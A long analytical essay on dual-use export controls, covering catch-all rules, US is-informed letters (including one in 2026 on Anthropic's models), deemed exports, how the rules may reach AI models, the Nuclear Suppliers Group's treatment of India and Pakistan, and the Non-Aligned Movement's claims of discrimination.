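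The case for the 2005 change is reasonable, but the case for the nuclear list is weaker. Nobody has a legitimate use for chemical weapons, so exempting friendly countries would protect no lawful trade. The argument for the nuclear list is that enrichment is a lawful industry and checking every sale to a Dutch plant would waste officials' time. But that applies equally to any safeguarded plant in a state with a good record, and the list has not changed in 25 years.

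### The is-informed letter

An is-informed letter is a notice from the US government to an individual exporter that a specific transfer needs a licence. Under both weapons rules, only BIS's Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration can give this notice or direct someone else to. The notice can be oral, but a signed letter must follow within two working days. The legal ground is an "unacceptable risk" that the goods will be used in, or diverted to, the weapons activities the rule covers. The licence requirement applies even if the exporter did not know of or suspect that risk.

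The letter binds whoever receives it. According to BIS's guidance, it specifies the items or activities it covers, how BIS will judge licence applications, and how to apply. A company that ships without a licence faces the same administrative or criminal penalties as for any other breach of licensing law. A competitor that has received no letter can keep selling the same product to the same customer, unless it knows of a weapons use.

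BIS can impose these controls by letter without consulting anybody first. A letter takes effect immediately and avoids the public comment that a new regulation would normally involve (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). The government doesn't publish the letters. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) describes them as a fairly regular tool against exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often used before a public rule.

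A company that objects to an is-informed letter can appeal to the Under Secretary who runs BIS. BIS's *Appeals and Judicial Review* gives anyone "directly and adversely affected" by a BIS administrative action 45 days to appeal, and it does not exclude is-informed letters. The Under Secretary may refuse a hearing but must give written reasons for the decision, which is final. The licence requirement stays in force during the appeal unless the Under Secretary suspends it. If the case reaches a court, the government may show classified evidence to the judge but not to the company. A foreign buyer is in a worse position because neither weapons rule requires BIS to tell it that a letter exists.

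This process is slow compared with the letters themselves. In June 2026 a letter required Anthropic, an AI developer, to obtain a licence before any foreign person could use two of its models. The Commerce Department withdrew the letter after 18 days (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026), well before the deadline for filing an appeal.

European governments have a similar power under Article 4, though they share more about how they use it. A government that imposes a catch-all requirement must inform its customs officers. It must also give the other member states and the European Commission the relevant details, including the items and end-users, unless it considers them too sensitive to share.

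### Where the exporter's knowledge comes from

An order can raise what BIS calls a red flag, for example when a small bakery wants a high-vacuum pump or a factory buying a complicated machine turns down installation and training. The exporter then has a duty to find an explanation. If it can't, BIS expects it to abandon the sale or apply for a licence.

Exporters often learn about risky buyers from the government, which can warn them without imposing a licence requirement. Since March 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has sent companies lists of foreign firms that, according to commercial trade data, have been diverting sensitive goods to Russia. Under Project Guardian, it asks a company or university to watch for a particular customer or product enquiry, hold any such order and call the local enforcement office. It also sends "red flag" letters, which warn that a customer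 may have illegally passed on the same type of item before.

BIS designed much of this with Russia in mind, but it also affects the weapons catch-alls because they use the same definition of knowledge. A red-flag letter doesn't require the recipient to get a licence, but the recipient will find it very hard to argue later that it didn't know. When BIS sets penalties, it treats a sale made despite an unresolved warning as an aggravating factor. In practice, officials can therefore bring an exporter under the control by giving it the knowledge that the control requires.

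### Four hard cases

Suppose a German company sells an unlisted valve to a trading firm in a country with no weapons programme, and the firm plans to resell it to a nerve-agent plant elsewhere. Article 4 covers the sale because the rule depends on the valve's intended use, not its first destination. But the intended use is hard to detect when the paperwork lists only the trading firm's warehouse. American rules also apply to re-exports and to transfers within a foreign country, so a trader who knowingly resells an American valve to the plant without a licence breaks American law.

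If a broker in Hamburg arranges a sale between two countries outside the EU, the sale is harder to control because the goods never cross an EU border. The regulation controls brokering for weapons uses only if the goods are on the list. Each member state may extend the control to unlisted goods, so the same deal could need a licence in one member state but not in another.

Article 4 of the EU regulation covers unlisted know-how as well as unlisted hardware, because the regulation's definition of a dual-use item includes technology. The regulation counts sending software or technology abroad by email, fax or telephone as an export, and describing a process aloud in a phone call can be enough. The Australia Group first agreed to control such "intangible transfers" in 2002. But they involve no physical shipment for customs officers to inspect, and investigators usually have to reconstruct them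 from company records afterwards.

University research is hard to control because so much of it is meant to be shared. The Nuclear Suppliers Group exempts technology "in the public domain", which anyone may pass on without restriction, and basic scientific research, which aims mainly to understand fundamental principles. A published paper on why certain coatings resist acid qualifies for both exemptions. If the same chemists then send a foreign partner an unpublished recipe for coating a reactor, neither exemption applies, because the recipe isn't public and has a practical aim. Brockmann finds that worries about chemical and biological proliferation have shifted towards this kind of collaboration. The nuclear group's exemptions are in the notes to its control list, so it is less clear that they would protect a researcher who knew of a weapons purpose.

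A transfer can count as an export even when nothing leaves the country. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that, under American law, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence, so the control is still destination-based. For example, a pump manufacturer in Ohio that gives controlled drawings to a Brazilian engineer it employs on a work visa has exported them to Brazil, and it needs a licence if shipping them there would require one. If she becomes an American permanent resident, the company no longer needs a licence to give her the drawings.

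The closest European rule depends on where people live. Someone in the EU may need a licence to give technical help to a visitor who lives outside the Union, if the help concerns listed goods and the adviser knows of a weapons use or has been told of one by the authorities. A Brazilian who has settled in Munich, for example, doesn't count as a visitor. The rule also exempts residents of the nine destinations covered by the EU's standing export permission, so Europe too has a control on use that is less strict for friendly countries.

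Deemed exports mostly concern listed technology, because an employer seldom has reason to think its engineer is working for a foreign weapons programme. An is-informed letter can extend the deemed-export rules to unlisted items. The June letter covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

### Unpredictable, uneven and perhaps too effective

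Exporters complain most about unpredictability. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023) quotes a lawyer who objected that the letters cover items on no control list and don't treat every company equally. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, similarly complains that in the Anthropic case the government published no standard for what had triggered the control or what would satisfy it.

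The usual defence of controlling exports by letter is that it is fast and secret. A public rule takes time to write and gives the buyer a chance to order quickly or change its name. This argument seems to me strong for a letter about one front company, where the evidence may come from an informant, but much weaker for a letter about a product with customers everywhere. There is then no particular buyer to hide the control from, and competitors of the company that receives the letter need to know whether they will be restricted next.

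The second complaint is that members use catch-alls unevenly. A Spanish and a Danish company with the same doubts about the same customer may have different duties, because each EU government chooses whether to adopt the suspicion trigger. The European Commission (2026) publishes a notice of the national measures so that exporters can look up which controls apply where. Although the national laws still differ, sharing information about individual cases also helps, because a government that learns of a neighbour's decision can impose the same requirement by informing its own exporters.

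Catch-alls may also make exporters too cautious. A company loses only one sale by dropping a doubtful order, but it can face criminal penalties if it guesses wrong. A company with few customers in a country might sensibly stop selling there, and its honest customers would never learn why. The European procedure reduces this problem a little, because a company can report its concern and officials may answer that it needs no licence.

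Figures on refusals don't show how common any of this is. Neither group publishes a count of catch-all refusals, and the nearest public numbers cover all dual-use goods, listed and unlisted. The European Commission reports that member states refused 487 transactions in 2024, worth €0.2 billion, against 133,470 authorisations and notifications. That is fewer than four refusals per thousand, but most of the 133,470 were sales under general authorisations, which don't involve a case-by-case decision. Governments granted 18,549 individual licences that year, so if all the refusals were of individual applications, they turned down about one in forty. Neither rate includes orders that companies dropped on their own.

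### When do the existing rules cover AI?

Few entries on the lists were written with AI in mind, but existing controls can still apply to it. In a 2026 analysis for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Brockmann examines how they apply to algorithms, training data and finished models. Any of these can count as software or as technology under export law, and each category has its own test.

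Software is controlled if a list specifically describes it, or if it was "specially designed or modified" for the development, production or use of a listed item. A model built to run a listed machine tool could meet that test. Technology is controlled only if it is "required" for a listed item to reach the performance that put that item on the list. Governments differ in how they interpret both phrases, so the same model may need a licence in one country and not in another.

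Basic machine-learning algorithms will usually fail the "required" test because they have so many other uses. Training data is less clear-cut. Raw data enables little by itself, but as developers select, label and structure it, it increasingly reflects what they want the model to do. The finished model reflects those choices too, and an exporter can use them as evidence of its purpose. Such evidence is most useful for specialised systems. A general-purpose assistant isn't specially designed for any listed item, even if it can give useful advice about hundreds of them. The lists also generally exempt software and technology in the public domain, which would seem to include most openly downloadable models.

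Catch-all controls apply regardless of an item's design or performance. SIPRI's analysis concludes that they already cover unlisted software and technology bound for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. If a European developer knows that a foreign ministry wants its model for nerve-agent work, existing law therefore requires the developer to notify its own government before sending the model, just as it would require of a pump manufacturer.

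It is much less certain that a developer exports anything when someone abroad queries a model on an American server. Rozenshtein separates three things that a government might try to control. The model's weights, the numbers that make it work, fit export law best, but they stay on the server. An individual answer might count as technology if it contained information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. Access to the running model fits least well. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and that in 2016 it said merely potential access to technology was not a release. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend controls to remote access, which would be unnecessary if existing law clearly covered it. The European Union's definition of an export includes "making available" software electronically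 to people abroad, which might cover hosted models but does not clearly do so.

Even where the law applies, a catch-all depends on somebody knowing the purpose. A pump manufacturer has a delivery address, a quantity and often a signed statement of use, but a company that runs a public AI model has account details and whatever the user types, and a weapons chemist can describe the work as pesticide research. SIPRI's analysis recommends that governments say which uses of AI should trigger controls, publish guidance on the "required" and "specially designed" tests, and add list entries for particular sensitive systems such as facial recognition. These steps would help an exporter classify a specialised product but would do little for the developer of a general-purpose model, whose main difficulty is finding out who is asking and why.

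## Have the rules been applied evenly?

Two governments can apply the same guidelines in good faith and reach different decisions, so different outcomes don't prove unfairness. Comparing states in the same legal position is a better test. India, Pakistan and Israel, the three nuclear-armed states that never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, all fail to meet the Nuclear Suppliers Group's requirement for full-scope safeguards. Since 2008 India has been free to buy reactors and uranium from any member willing to sell. In that time Pakistan has bought reactors only from China, under a disputed reading of the rules, and Israel has bought none.

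### What India offered

The NPT requires less of a buyer outside the treaty than the Nuclear Suppliers Group does. According to the NPT Briefing Book's *Export Controls* (2026), the Zangger Committee, which interprets the treaty's export clause, requires such a buyer to accept IAEA safeguards on the imported items and the nuclear material they produce, and to keep that material out of explosives. India could accept those terms, and a few of its reactors already ran on them. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's 1992 rule required safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear material, which India could not have accepted without giving up its weapons programme.

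In 2005 the United States and India agreed on a way round this. India would divide its nuclear plants into civilian and military ones and open the civilian ones to inspection, and Washington would ask the suppliers for an exemption. The text they eventually adopted, the IAEA's *INFCIRC/734 (Corrected)* (2008), lists what India had promised:

- to separate the plants in phases, under a safeguards agreement that the IAEA's Board approved on 1 August 2008
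- to sign an Additional Protocol for the civilian plants
- to withhold enrichment and reprocessing technology from states that don't have it
- to run effective export controls and follow the group's guidelines and lists
- to continue its moratorium on nuclear tests, and to work towards a treaty banning production of material for bombs.

India chose which plants to call civilian. Its plan put 14 of the 22 power reactors it had operating or under construction under safeguards by 2014. Six of the 14 were already covered or due to be, so the plan added eight. The remaining eight of the 22 stayed outside safeguards, as did the fast breeder programme, which can produce plutonium suitable for weapons. India's moratorium on nuclear tests was a unilateral policy that it could end at any time.

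### Three days in Vienna

Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland resisted most openly. They wanted regular reviews of India's compliance, a ban on selling it enrichment and reprocessing technology, and an end to trade if it tested another bomb. The members failed to agree at a first meeting in August 2008 and met again on 4 September.

According to an account published by Pacific Forum (2019), the second day's talks broke up at 2.30 a.m. The main dispute was whether all cooperation should end automatically if India tested a nuclear weapon. Switzerland and New Zealand had accepted a revised draft, while Austria and Ireland held out, reportedly with encouragement from China. The chief American negotiator, John Rood, credited a statement by India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, with giving the talks momentum. The peace organisation WILPF (2008) instead blamed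 "strong-arm pressure" from the United States on the six. The two accounts are compatible, since a public reassurance from India would have made it easier for a small government to give way to the United States.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *NSG Public Statement* (2008) records that the members adopted the exemption by consensus on 6 September. The exemption allows them to sell India trigger-list and dual-use items for civilian plants under IAEA safeguards, and they must tell one another at each plenary which trigger-list sales they have approved.

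The main concession to India was that the waiver mentioned nuclear tests only indirectly, as Rediff's *No direct reference to nuclear tests in NSG waiver document* (2008) indicates in its headline. Any member can call a meeting if it thinks circumstances require one, and the members then act under paragraph 16 of the guidelines, which covers nuclear explosions and allows for ending trade. The holdouts therefore got a procedure instead of an automatic cut-off. Members can stop trade collectively only if Russia and France, two of India's most likely suppliers, agree, although each government can still stop its own sales.

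### What India bought

Mukherjee (2008) *Statement by Minister of External Affairs Mr. Pranab Mukherjee* announced that India could now "resume full civil nuclear cooperation". France and the United States signed cooperation agreements with India within five weeks. Uranium probably mattered most at first, because a fuel shortage had left Indian reactors running at around half capacity. India later bought uranium from Russia, Kazakhstan, France, Canada and Uzbekistan.

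Reactor sales were more disappointing for the United States, which had sponsored India's exemption. Russia has begun building four more reactors at Kudankulam, in southern India, where it had already built two. No American or French company had started building a reactor in India by the end of 2025, largely because a 2010 Indian law exposed suppliers to claims after an accident.

### Was the exemption a good bargain?

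Defenders of the exemption point out that India was going to keep its nuclear weapons anyway. The old rule had failed to make India disarm or join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it left most of the country's reactors without inspectors. The exemption brought eight more reactors under lasting safeguards and committed India, a capable exporter, to the group's rules. India also had a fairly good record of not selling sensitive nuclear technology to others.

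The Arms Control Association's *Statement on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2008) called the exemption "a nonproliferation disaster of historic proportions". Critics like the association object that other states gave up the right to nuclear weapons and accepted full inspection in return for civilian trade, while India got the trade and kept its weapons. WILPF went further, saying that the exemption broke the treaty. That is doubtful, because the Zangger Committee's reading permits sales to states outside the treaty if the goods are under safeguards. But in exempting India, the suppliers set aside a political commitment that the treaty's parties had made in 1995, that new supply deals should require full-scope safeguards and a binding promise not to acquire nuclear weapons.

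Some also worry that imported fuel frees India's own uranium for bombs. SIPRI put India's arsenal at about 190 warheads in early 2026, according to the Beijing Bulletin's *With approx 190 warheads, India widens nuke arsenal lead over Pakistan* (2026), up from between 60 and 70 in 2008. Yet SIPRI's figure for Pakistan rose from about 60 to about 170 by 2025 without any exemption. The comparison also weakens the argument that India's testing moratorium, kept since 1998, counts in the exemption's favour, because Pakistan has kept one too.

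The gain in inspections seems real but modest. Writing the exemption for India by name was the more avoidable mistake. Published conditions for any state outside the treaty would have given Pakistan and Israel something to work towards, and Israel had circulated a similar proposal in 2007.

### China's reactors in Pakistan

China agreed to build Pakistan's first reactor at Chashma in the early 1990s and a second shortly before it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004. The group's guidelines allow both deals because they exempt agreements that a supplier made before accepting them. Members knew about the second reactor when they admitted China.

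Around 2010, China confirmed that it would build two more reactors at Chashma, in Pakistan. It argued that they came under a nuclear cooperation agreement from before it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004. American officials replied that China had not mentioned these reactors when it joined. China then sold Pakistan two much larger reactors at Karachi, which began operating in 2021 and 2022. Construction of a fifth unit at Chashma started in December 2024.

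Whether these sales broke the guidelines depends on what counts as an "agreement". If a general promise of cooperation is enough, a supplier can keep adding reactors and the exemption for old contracts never ends. A narrower reading would exempt only plants that the parties had already agreed on. China's case is hard to check because the agreement isn't public. But paragraph 4(d) of the guidelines, in the 2011 version that the IAEA circulated, sets two obligations even for exempt agreements. The supplier must require safeguards on what it sells, which China has done, and must strive to apply the full-scope rule as early as possible. Selling a new reactor two decades later is hard to reconcile with the second obligation, which makes the broad reading difficult to defend.

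Russia had stretched the rules for India in much the same way. It built the first two Kudankulam reactors under a 1988 agreement that predated the full-scope rule. In 2001 it sent fuel to India's Tarapur plant under the exception for urgent safety needs, although most other members objected. The group did not punish Russia or China.

In practice, India and Pakistan are in more similar positions than the formal rules suggest, because both run imported reactors under safeguards that cover only part of their nuclear activity. But India can choose among suppliers, while Pakistan depends on a single supplier, which can set its own terms.

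Pakistan complains that it tested nuclear weapons in the same month as India, May 1998, and that the UN Security Council condemned both in one resolution, but only India got an exemption from the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules. The usual answer is that the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan ran a network that sold centrifuge technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. That was a good reason for suppliers to refuse Pakistan in 2008, but it is a poor one for never saying what Pakistan would have to do to qualify, particularly since Pakistan has tightened its export controls and declared that it follows the group's guidelines.

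### Two applications that went nowhere

India applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group in May 2016, and Pakistan applied a week later. The members met in Seoul that June and agreed only to keep discussing how states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty might take part, according to World Nuclear News' *No decision on India's NSG membership* (2016).

Accounts differ on who blocked India's bid to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Pakistan's Express Tribune (2016) reported that 47 of the 48 members had backed India before opposition led by China led to the bid being blocked. The News International's *Balancing non-proliferation and commercial interest* says Switzerland and Austria, like China, were unwilling to relent, so the figure of 47 is probably too high. China publicly maintains that India must first join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to India TV's *India must sign Non-Proliferation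 Treaty to gain entry into Nuclear Suppliers Group*. Only countries that tested before 1967 can join the treaty as nuclear-weapon states, so China is in effect asking India to disarm.

China can point to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's membership criteria, which include belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty or an equivalent agreement. But the group describes these criteria as factors to consider, and it has been flexible before. France was a member from the start but joined the treaty only in 1992.

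If India were admitted first, it could also veto Pakistan's admission for good. A draft circulated in late 2016 by Rafael Grossi, the group's previous chair, would reportedly have had one newcomer from outside the treaty promise not to block another. The members didn't adopt it. India's bid was still pending in January 2026, when the Indian think tank CAPSS (2026) listed China and some European states as its opponents. In June, India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms constructive approach* reported another statement of support.

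India had more success with the other export control regimes, joining the Missile Technology Control Regime in 2016, the Wassenaar Arrangement on conventional arms in 2017 and the Australia Group in 2018. China belongs to none of these, which may explain why India was admitted. It was also simpler for the Australia Group to admit India because it didn't need to make an exception. India belongs to both the chemical and the biological weapons conventions, as the group's members must, and had destroyed its declared chemical weapons by 2009.

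### The clause that fits Argentina and Brazil

The 2011 conditions for enrichment and reprocessing sales also affected India. Its 2008 exemption had left "sensitive exports" subject to paragraphs 6 and 7 of the guidelines, which at the time mainly called for restraint. In 2011 the members rewrote both paragraphs and made treaty membership a condition. This narrowed India's exemption without changing its text, and Indian officials protested.

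Argentina and Brazil fared better. Both belong to the treaty and have full-scope safeguards, but neither has accepted an Additional Protocol. Brazil has been especially reluctant to give inspectors wider access to its enrichment technology. Requiring the protocol without exception would have made both countries ineligible under the rules of a group they belong to, and either could have blocked the text. The members instead agreed to accept a regional inspection arrangement until the recipient has a protocol.

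The clause names no parties, but it describes the system in ABACC's *Agreement between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil*. ABACC is the joint agency through which Argentina and Brazil inspect each other's plants, alongside the IAEA. The system is still active. ENULA's *La ARN coordinó la 23° Reunión del Comité de Enlace* (2025) reports that the two governments, ABACC and the IAEA met in Buenos Aires in October 2025 to discuss it. In 2026 Argentina described its safeguards as more demanding than the treaty requires.

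That is a fair description, since few countries let a neighbour inspect their nuclear plants. But the treaty doesn't require an Additional Protocol either, so that doesn't show that the regional system is an adequate substitute. The protocol mainly helps inspectors find activities that a state has not declared, while ABACC mostly verifies declared material. "Pending this" also has no deadline, and fifteen years have passed. Egypt, another treaty member with full-scope safeguards and no protocol, can't use the clause because it has no regional system, and it had no vote when the group's members wrote the clause.

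### Consensus since the invasion of Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine both belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. According to Brockmann's *The multilateral export control regimes*, the members could no longer agree on a public statement at their annual plenary after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. They still agreed on two small technical changes that year, which brought the controls on flow-forming machines and centrifuge rotors into line with those on gas centrifuges. In 2023 they again issued no joint statement but added new entries on heavy-water production, according to Brockmann and Héau's *The multilateral export control regimes*.

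This has continued. DIRCO's *Chair’s Statement, Plenary Meeting of the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2025), a short text that South Africa published in the chair's name in July 2025, doesn't mention any application for membership. *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi* (Tropepi, 2026), which covers the group's work since 2022, doesn't mention any either. It reports list changes after the 2023, 2024 and 2025 plenaries and a review of the enrichment rules that left the arrangements for joint enrichment ventures unchanged.

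The deadlock over India began before Russia invaded Ukraine. No state has joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group since 2013, and the Seoul meeting failed six years before the invasion. The war has probably made any bargain over India, Pakistan or China's reactor sales harder to reach, because members would now have to agree despite their dispute over the war.

When a group is blocked, its members can also act outside it. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* describes how Russia vetoed several additions to the Wassenaar Arrangement's lists, after which a growing number of states and the EU adopted controls on those items themselves. This keeps the controls up to date, but exporters in different member states then work under different lists. Russia is not a member of the Australia Group, so it could not object when that group condemned its invasion of Ukraine.

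### What explains the pattern?

The United States sponsored India's exemption in 2008 because it wanted a stronger partner in Asia, partly to balance China. But friendship doesn't explain every outcome. Israel is at least as close to the United States and got no exemption, and China supplied Pakistan's reactors over American objections.

The size of the market helps explain why Russia and France supported India. It doesn't explain why Ireland and New Zealand gave way, since neither has reactors to sell. Pakistan wasn't a commercially attractive customer either, because China had to lend it much of the money for the Karachi plants.

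Conduct explains some of the difference in how the Nuclear Suppliers Group has treated India and Pakistan, mainly because of A. Q. Khan's nuclear smuggling network in Pakistan. But the group was founded because India used imports meant for peaceful purposes in its 1974 nuclear test. Conduct also can't explain why India won an exemption from the group's export rules in 2008 but failed to gain membership in 2016, since its record had not become noticeably worse in between.

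The consensus rule explains the failure in 2016 and the lack of any joint response to China's sales. Yet the same rule applied in 2008, when any of the six objectors could have stopped the exemption. The News International's commentary suggests the outcome changed because the United States had less leverage in 2016. Austria and Ireland had found it hard to hold out alone against Washington in 2008, but they had less to fear in 2016 because China also objected.

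A powerful sponsor and the absence of an equally powerful opponent probably best explain the uneven treatment. India had both in 2008, but only the sponsor in 2016. China could protect its own sales to Pakistan because any joint finding against them would have needed its consent, and Argentina and Brazil could protect themselves because they had votes. Israel's case suggests that a friendly state must also be willing to use political capital to secure an exemption.

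This explanation is based on a few cases, all involving states with unusual nuclear programmes. Most countries belong to the treaty, have full-scope safeguards and have never needed an exemption. For them, any uneven treatment would appear in individual licensing decisions, which the members keep confidential.

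## Why does the Non-Aligned Movement call the controls discriminatory, and is it right?

Of the roughly 120 states in the Non-Aligned Movement, only Belarus and South Africa belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and only India belongs to the Australia Group. Nearly all the others buy listed goods under rules they had no part in writing. The Movement grew out of the Cold War, when its founders wanted to stay outside both blocs, and its members are very different from one another (Singapore, Iran and Malawi all belong). But its diplomats have made much the same argument about export controls for more than thirty years:

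1. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the two weapons conventions give every party a right to peaceful technology.
2. Suppliers who chose their own membership restrict that technology, even for parties that have kept their promises.
3. The restrictions fall mainly on developing countries.
4. States should therefore negotiate any controls together, in a forum open to all of them.

These claims need separate answers. For example, whether a treaty creates a right is a legal question, while the size of the burden is an empirical one that hardly anyone has measured.

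### What did the treaties promise?

For nuclear goods, the Movement relies on Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. According to Maletta and colleagues, the Movement's members read the article's promise of the fullest possible exchange as giving every party a right to training, research and material support without discrimination. Article IV also encourages parties "in a position to do so" to help develop peaceful nuclear energy, with attention to the needs of developing areas. On this reading, help is part of what states were owed for giving up the bomb.

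The United States argued in 2005 that Article IV gives no unconditional right to technology, and that a supplier may first judge whether a transfer fits the treaty's non-proliferation aims. France had taken a middle position in 2004, arguing that the right covers only non-sensitive items but that suppliers might need to check whether their rules on ordinary equipment had become too strict.

SIPRI (2024) supports the suppliers on the narrow legal point. None of the three treaties obliges a party to transfer technology, and all of them set requirements that the importing state must meet first. This seems correct, because a right to take part in an exchange doesn't entitle a state to receive any particular item.

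The reply is weaker when suppliers act together. If one government refuses a sale, the buyer can try another. But when more than forty governments share their refusals and consult before approving a sale that another has refused, a buyer can lose most of the market at once. A right to take part in the exchange then has little practical value, even though no single supplier has broken a promise.

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives the Movement a stronger argument, because Article XI prohibits parties from restricting trade with one another in ways that are incompatible with the convention. Parties also agreed to review their trade regulations and make them consistent with it. A supplier therefore has to argue that its licensing is compatible with the convention, even if it never promised to sell anything. It usually cites the duty in Article I not to help anyone make chemical weapons. Requiring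 a licence is easy to defend on that ground, because a government can hardly honour the duty without checking where its chemicals go. Refusing a licence to a party that has complied with the convention is harder to defend, as is making that party wait for permission its competitors don't need.

The Movement accepts export controls that treat states differently depending on whether they have joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. The convention bans exports of certain chemicals, including thiodiglycol, to states that haven't joined. In a joint statement with China, the Non-Aligned Movement (2022) insisted that these states "should not derive any benefit" from the convention. The Movement objects to further distinctions among the states that have joined. The convention allows all 193 of its parties to buy thiodiglycol for peaceful use, but under American rules, only buyers in the Australia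 Group's 42 member states can get it without a licence.

### The Australia Group's promise of 1992

In the summer of 1992, negotiators in Geneva had nearly finished the Chemical Weapons Convention. The draft required developing countries to open their chemical plants to international inspectors, and some of those countries wanted to know whether the Australia Group's controls would continue even if they did. On 6 August Australia's ambassador, Paul O'Sullivan, said on the group's behalf that its members would review their controls in light of how the convention was working, "with the aim of removing such measures" for parties in full compliance. The convention opened for signature five months later.

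The Australia Group's members kept their export controls after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, and mostly tightened them. In October 1996, six months before it took effect, they announced that effective export controls would remain an essential means of meeting their obligations under the chemical and biological weapons conventions. They added the catch-all in 2002. The United States widened its licence requirement in 2005, although most of the countries newly covered had joined the Chemical Weapons Convention by then.

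Strictly speaking, the group may not have broken its word. It promised a review and stated an aim but set no date, and it limited the benefit to states in full compliance without saying who would judge compliance. But developing countries had good reason to take the statement as a commitment, because they heard it while deciding whether to accept inspections. The group gained from the promise at the time, so its later, narrow reading understandably caused resentment.

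The suppliers had a reasonable case for keeping some controls. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the Chemical Weapons Convention, visit declared plants but can't track every pump or reactor vessel. Joining the convention also doesn't prove that a state will comply with it. Syria joined in 2013, and OPCW investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in attacks in 2017 and 2018.

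That justifies controls on parties under suspicion, but the 1992 promise already excluded those parties. It doesn't explain why a copper refinery in Chile needs an American licence for a pump that a German refinery can buy without one. The best explanation is that Germany would apply the group's rules itself if the German refinery tried to sell the pump abroad. But a country outside the group can adopt the same rules, as Kazakhstan has, and American law still won't exempt it from the licence requirement.

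### Arguing over Articles X and XI

The dispute has continued at the OPCW, though it is now at least as much about money as about trade. In November 2007 the Movement and China proposed a plan of action for carrying out Article XI. In December 2011 the parties adopted a decision on the components of an agreed framework, which fell short of the proposed plan. Since then they have held workshops to review it, collected the ideas raised there and appointed a drafting committee to streamline the list.

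The Non-Aligned Movement (2023) and China were still asking the OPCW's Executive Council to take the 2007 proposals into account. They also wanted the OPCW's secretariat to report on gaps in carrying out the 2011 decision. They called Article XI "one of the core objectives" of the convention and demanded an end to discriminatory restrictions, giving as their example "unilateral coercive measures", the usual UN phrase for sanctions that the Security Council has not authorised. The passages on Article XI don't mention the Australia Group.

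In the same statement, the Movement criticised the OPCW for moving €2,080,288 out of its international cooperation programme since 2015, including €60,338 in 2021. That averages a little under €300,000 a year. The Movement also welcomed a recommendation to consider keeping the programme's unspent money in a special fund, so part of the problem may have been that the programme couldn't spend its budget, particularly during the pandemic. The complaint is fair, but it would still apply if the Australia Group didn't exist. The sums are also small enough that the richer parties could have settled this part of the dispute cheaply.

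The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors and no body like the OPCW. It has a small support unit, which among other things keeps a database of offers and requests for help. Between 1995 and 2001 the parties negotiated a protocol that would have added inspections. Several developing countries wanted the protocol to also limit export controls among parties, and Western governments refused to give up the Australia Group. In July 2001 the United States rejected the whole draft, arguing in part that it would weaken export controls.

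Without inspections, a party has no recognised way to show that its fermenters make vaccine, so suppliers have less evidence when they judge an order. This weakens the Movement's case for automatic access to biological equipment. But the argument is awkward for the United States, which rejected the protocol that would have provided inspections.

The Movement has also asked for a procedure to settle disputes over refused transfers under Article X. This would at least give buyers a hearing, which neither group's guidelines provide. In 2022 the convention's review conference asked for a mechanism to support Article X more generally. According to SIPRI, a working group was still discussing it at the end of 2024.

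### China takes the complaint to the General Assembly

In 2021 China brought the argument to the UN General Assembly with a resolution on peaceful uses. *UN General Assembly panel adopts China's draft arms-control resolution* (Zhang, 2021) describes it as China's first arms-control proposal there in thirty years. China has since introduced three more resolutions under the same title. The resolutions aren't binding, but support grew over the first three votes.

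| Adopted | For | Against | Abstaining | What the Assembly wanted from the control regimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 December 2021 | 78 | 53 | 32 | To be transparent and open to all states |
| 7 December 2022 | 94 | 53 | 28 | To be transparent and open to all states |
| 2 December 2024 | 105 | 53 | 24 | To be transparent and "inclusive, in line with their respective mandates" |

The number of votes against stayed the same, so China gained support mainly from governments that had not taken a side. Of the fifteen states that voted in favour in 2024 but not in 2022, seven had abstained, six had registered no vote, and only Liberia and Nauru had voted against. Four earlier supporters, including Côte d'Ivoire and El Salvador, no longer voted in favour. In 2021 the total in favour was far below the Movement's membership, so many governments that share its official position weren't ready to vote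 for a Chinese text about it.

All these resolutions assert broader rights than the treaties grant. Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty gives the treaty's parties a right that concerns only nuclear energy. The UN General Assembly's *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2021) extends the right to "all States" and to equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes in general. The 2021 text ties this right to "relevant international obligations", but the corresponding paragraph of the 2024 resolution with the same title drops that condition.

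In other respects the 2024 text is harsher about current practice but milder in its demands. In 2021 the Assembly noted that undue restrictions on exports to developing countries "persist". In 2024 it called them "increasing" and objected to sanctions and to attempts to impose them through the control regimes. But it no longer asked the regimes to admit every country, and it asked them only to avoid "undue" restrictions on the technology that developing countries need, whereas in 2021 it had wanted no restrictions at all. The call for open membership had sounded odd coming from China, which was blocking India's application to the Nuclear Suppliers Group at the time.

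### How members of the two groups voted

SIPRI tracked how several members of the regimes voted. China, Russia, Kazakhstan and South Africa voted for all of the first three resolutions, and Brazil moved from abstaining in 2022 to voting in favour in 2024. All five belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group and none to the Australia Group. India and Mexico, which are in the Australia Group, abstained each time. Argentina, which belongs to both groups, switched from abstaining to voting against.

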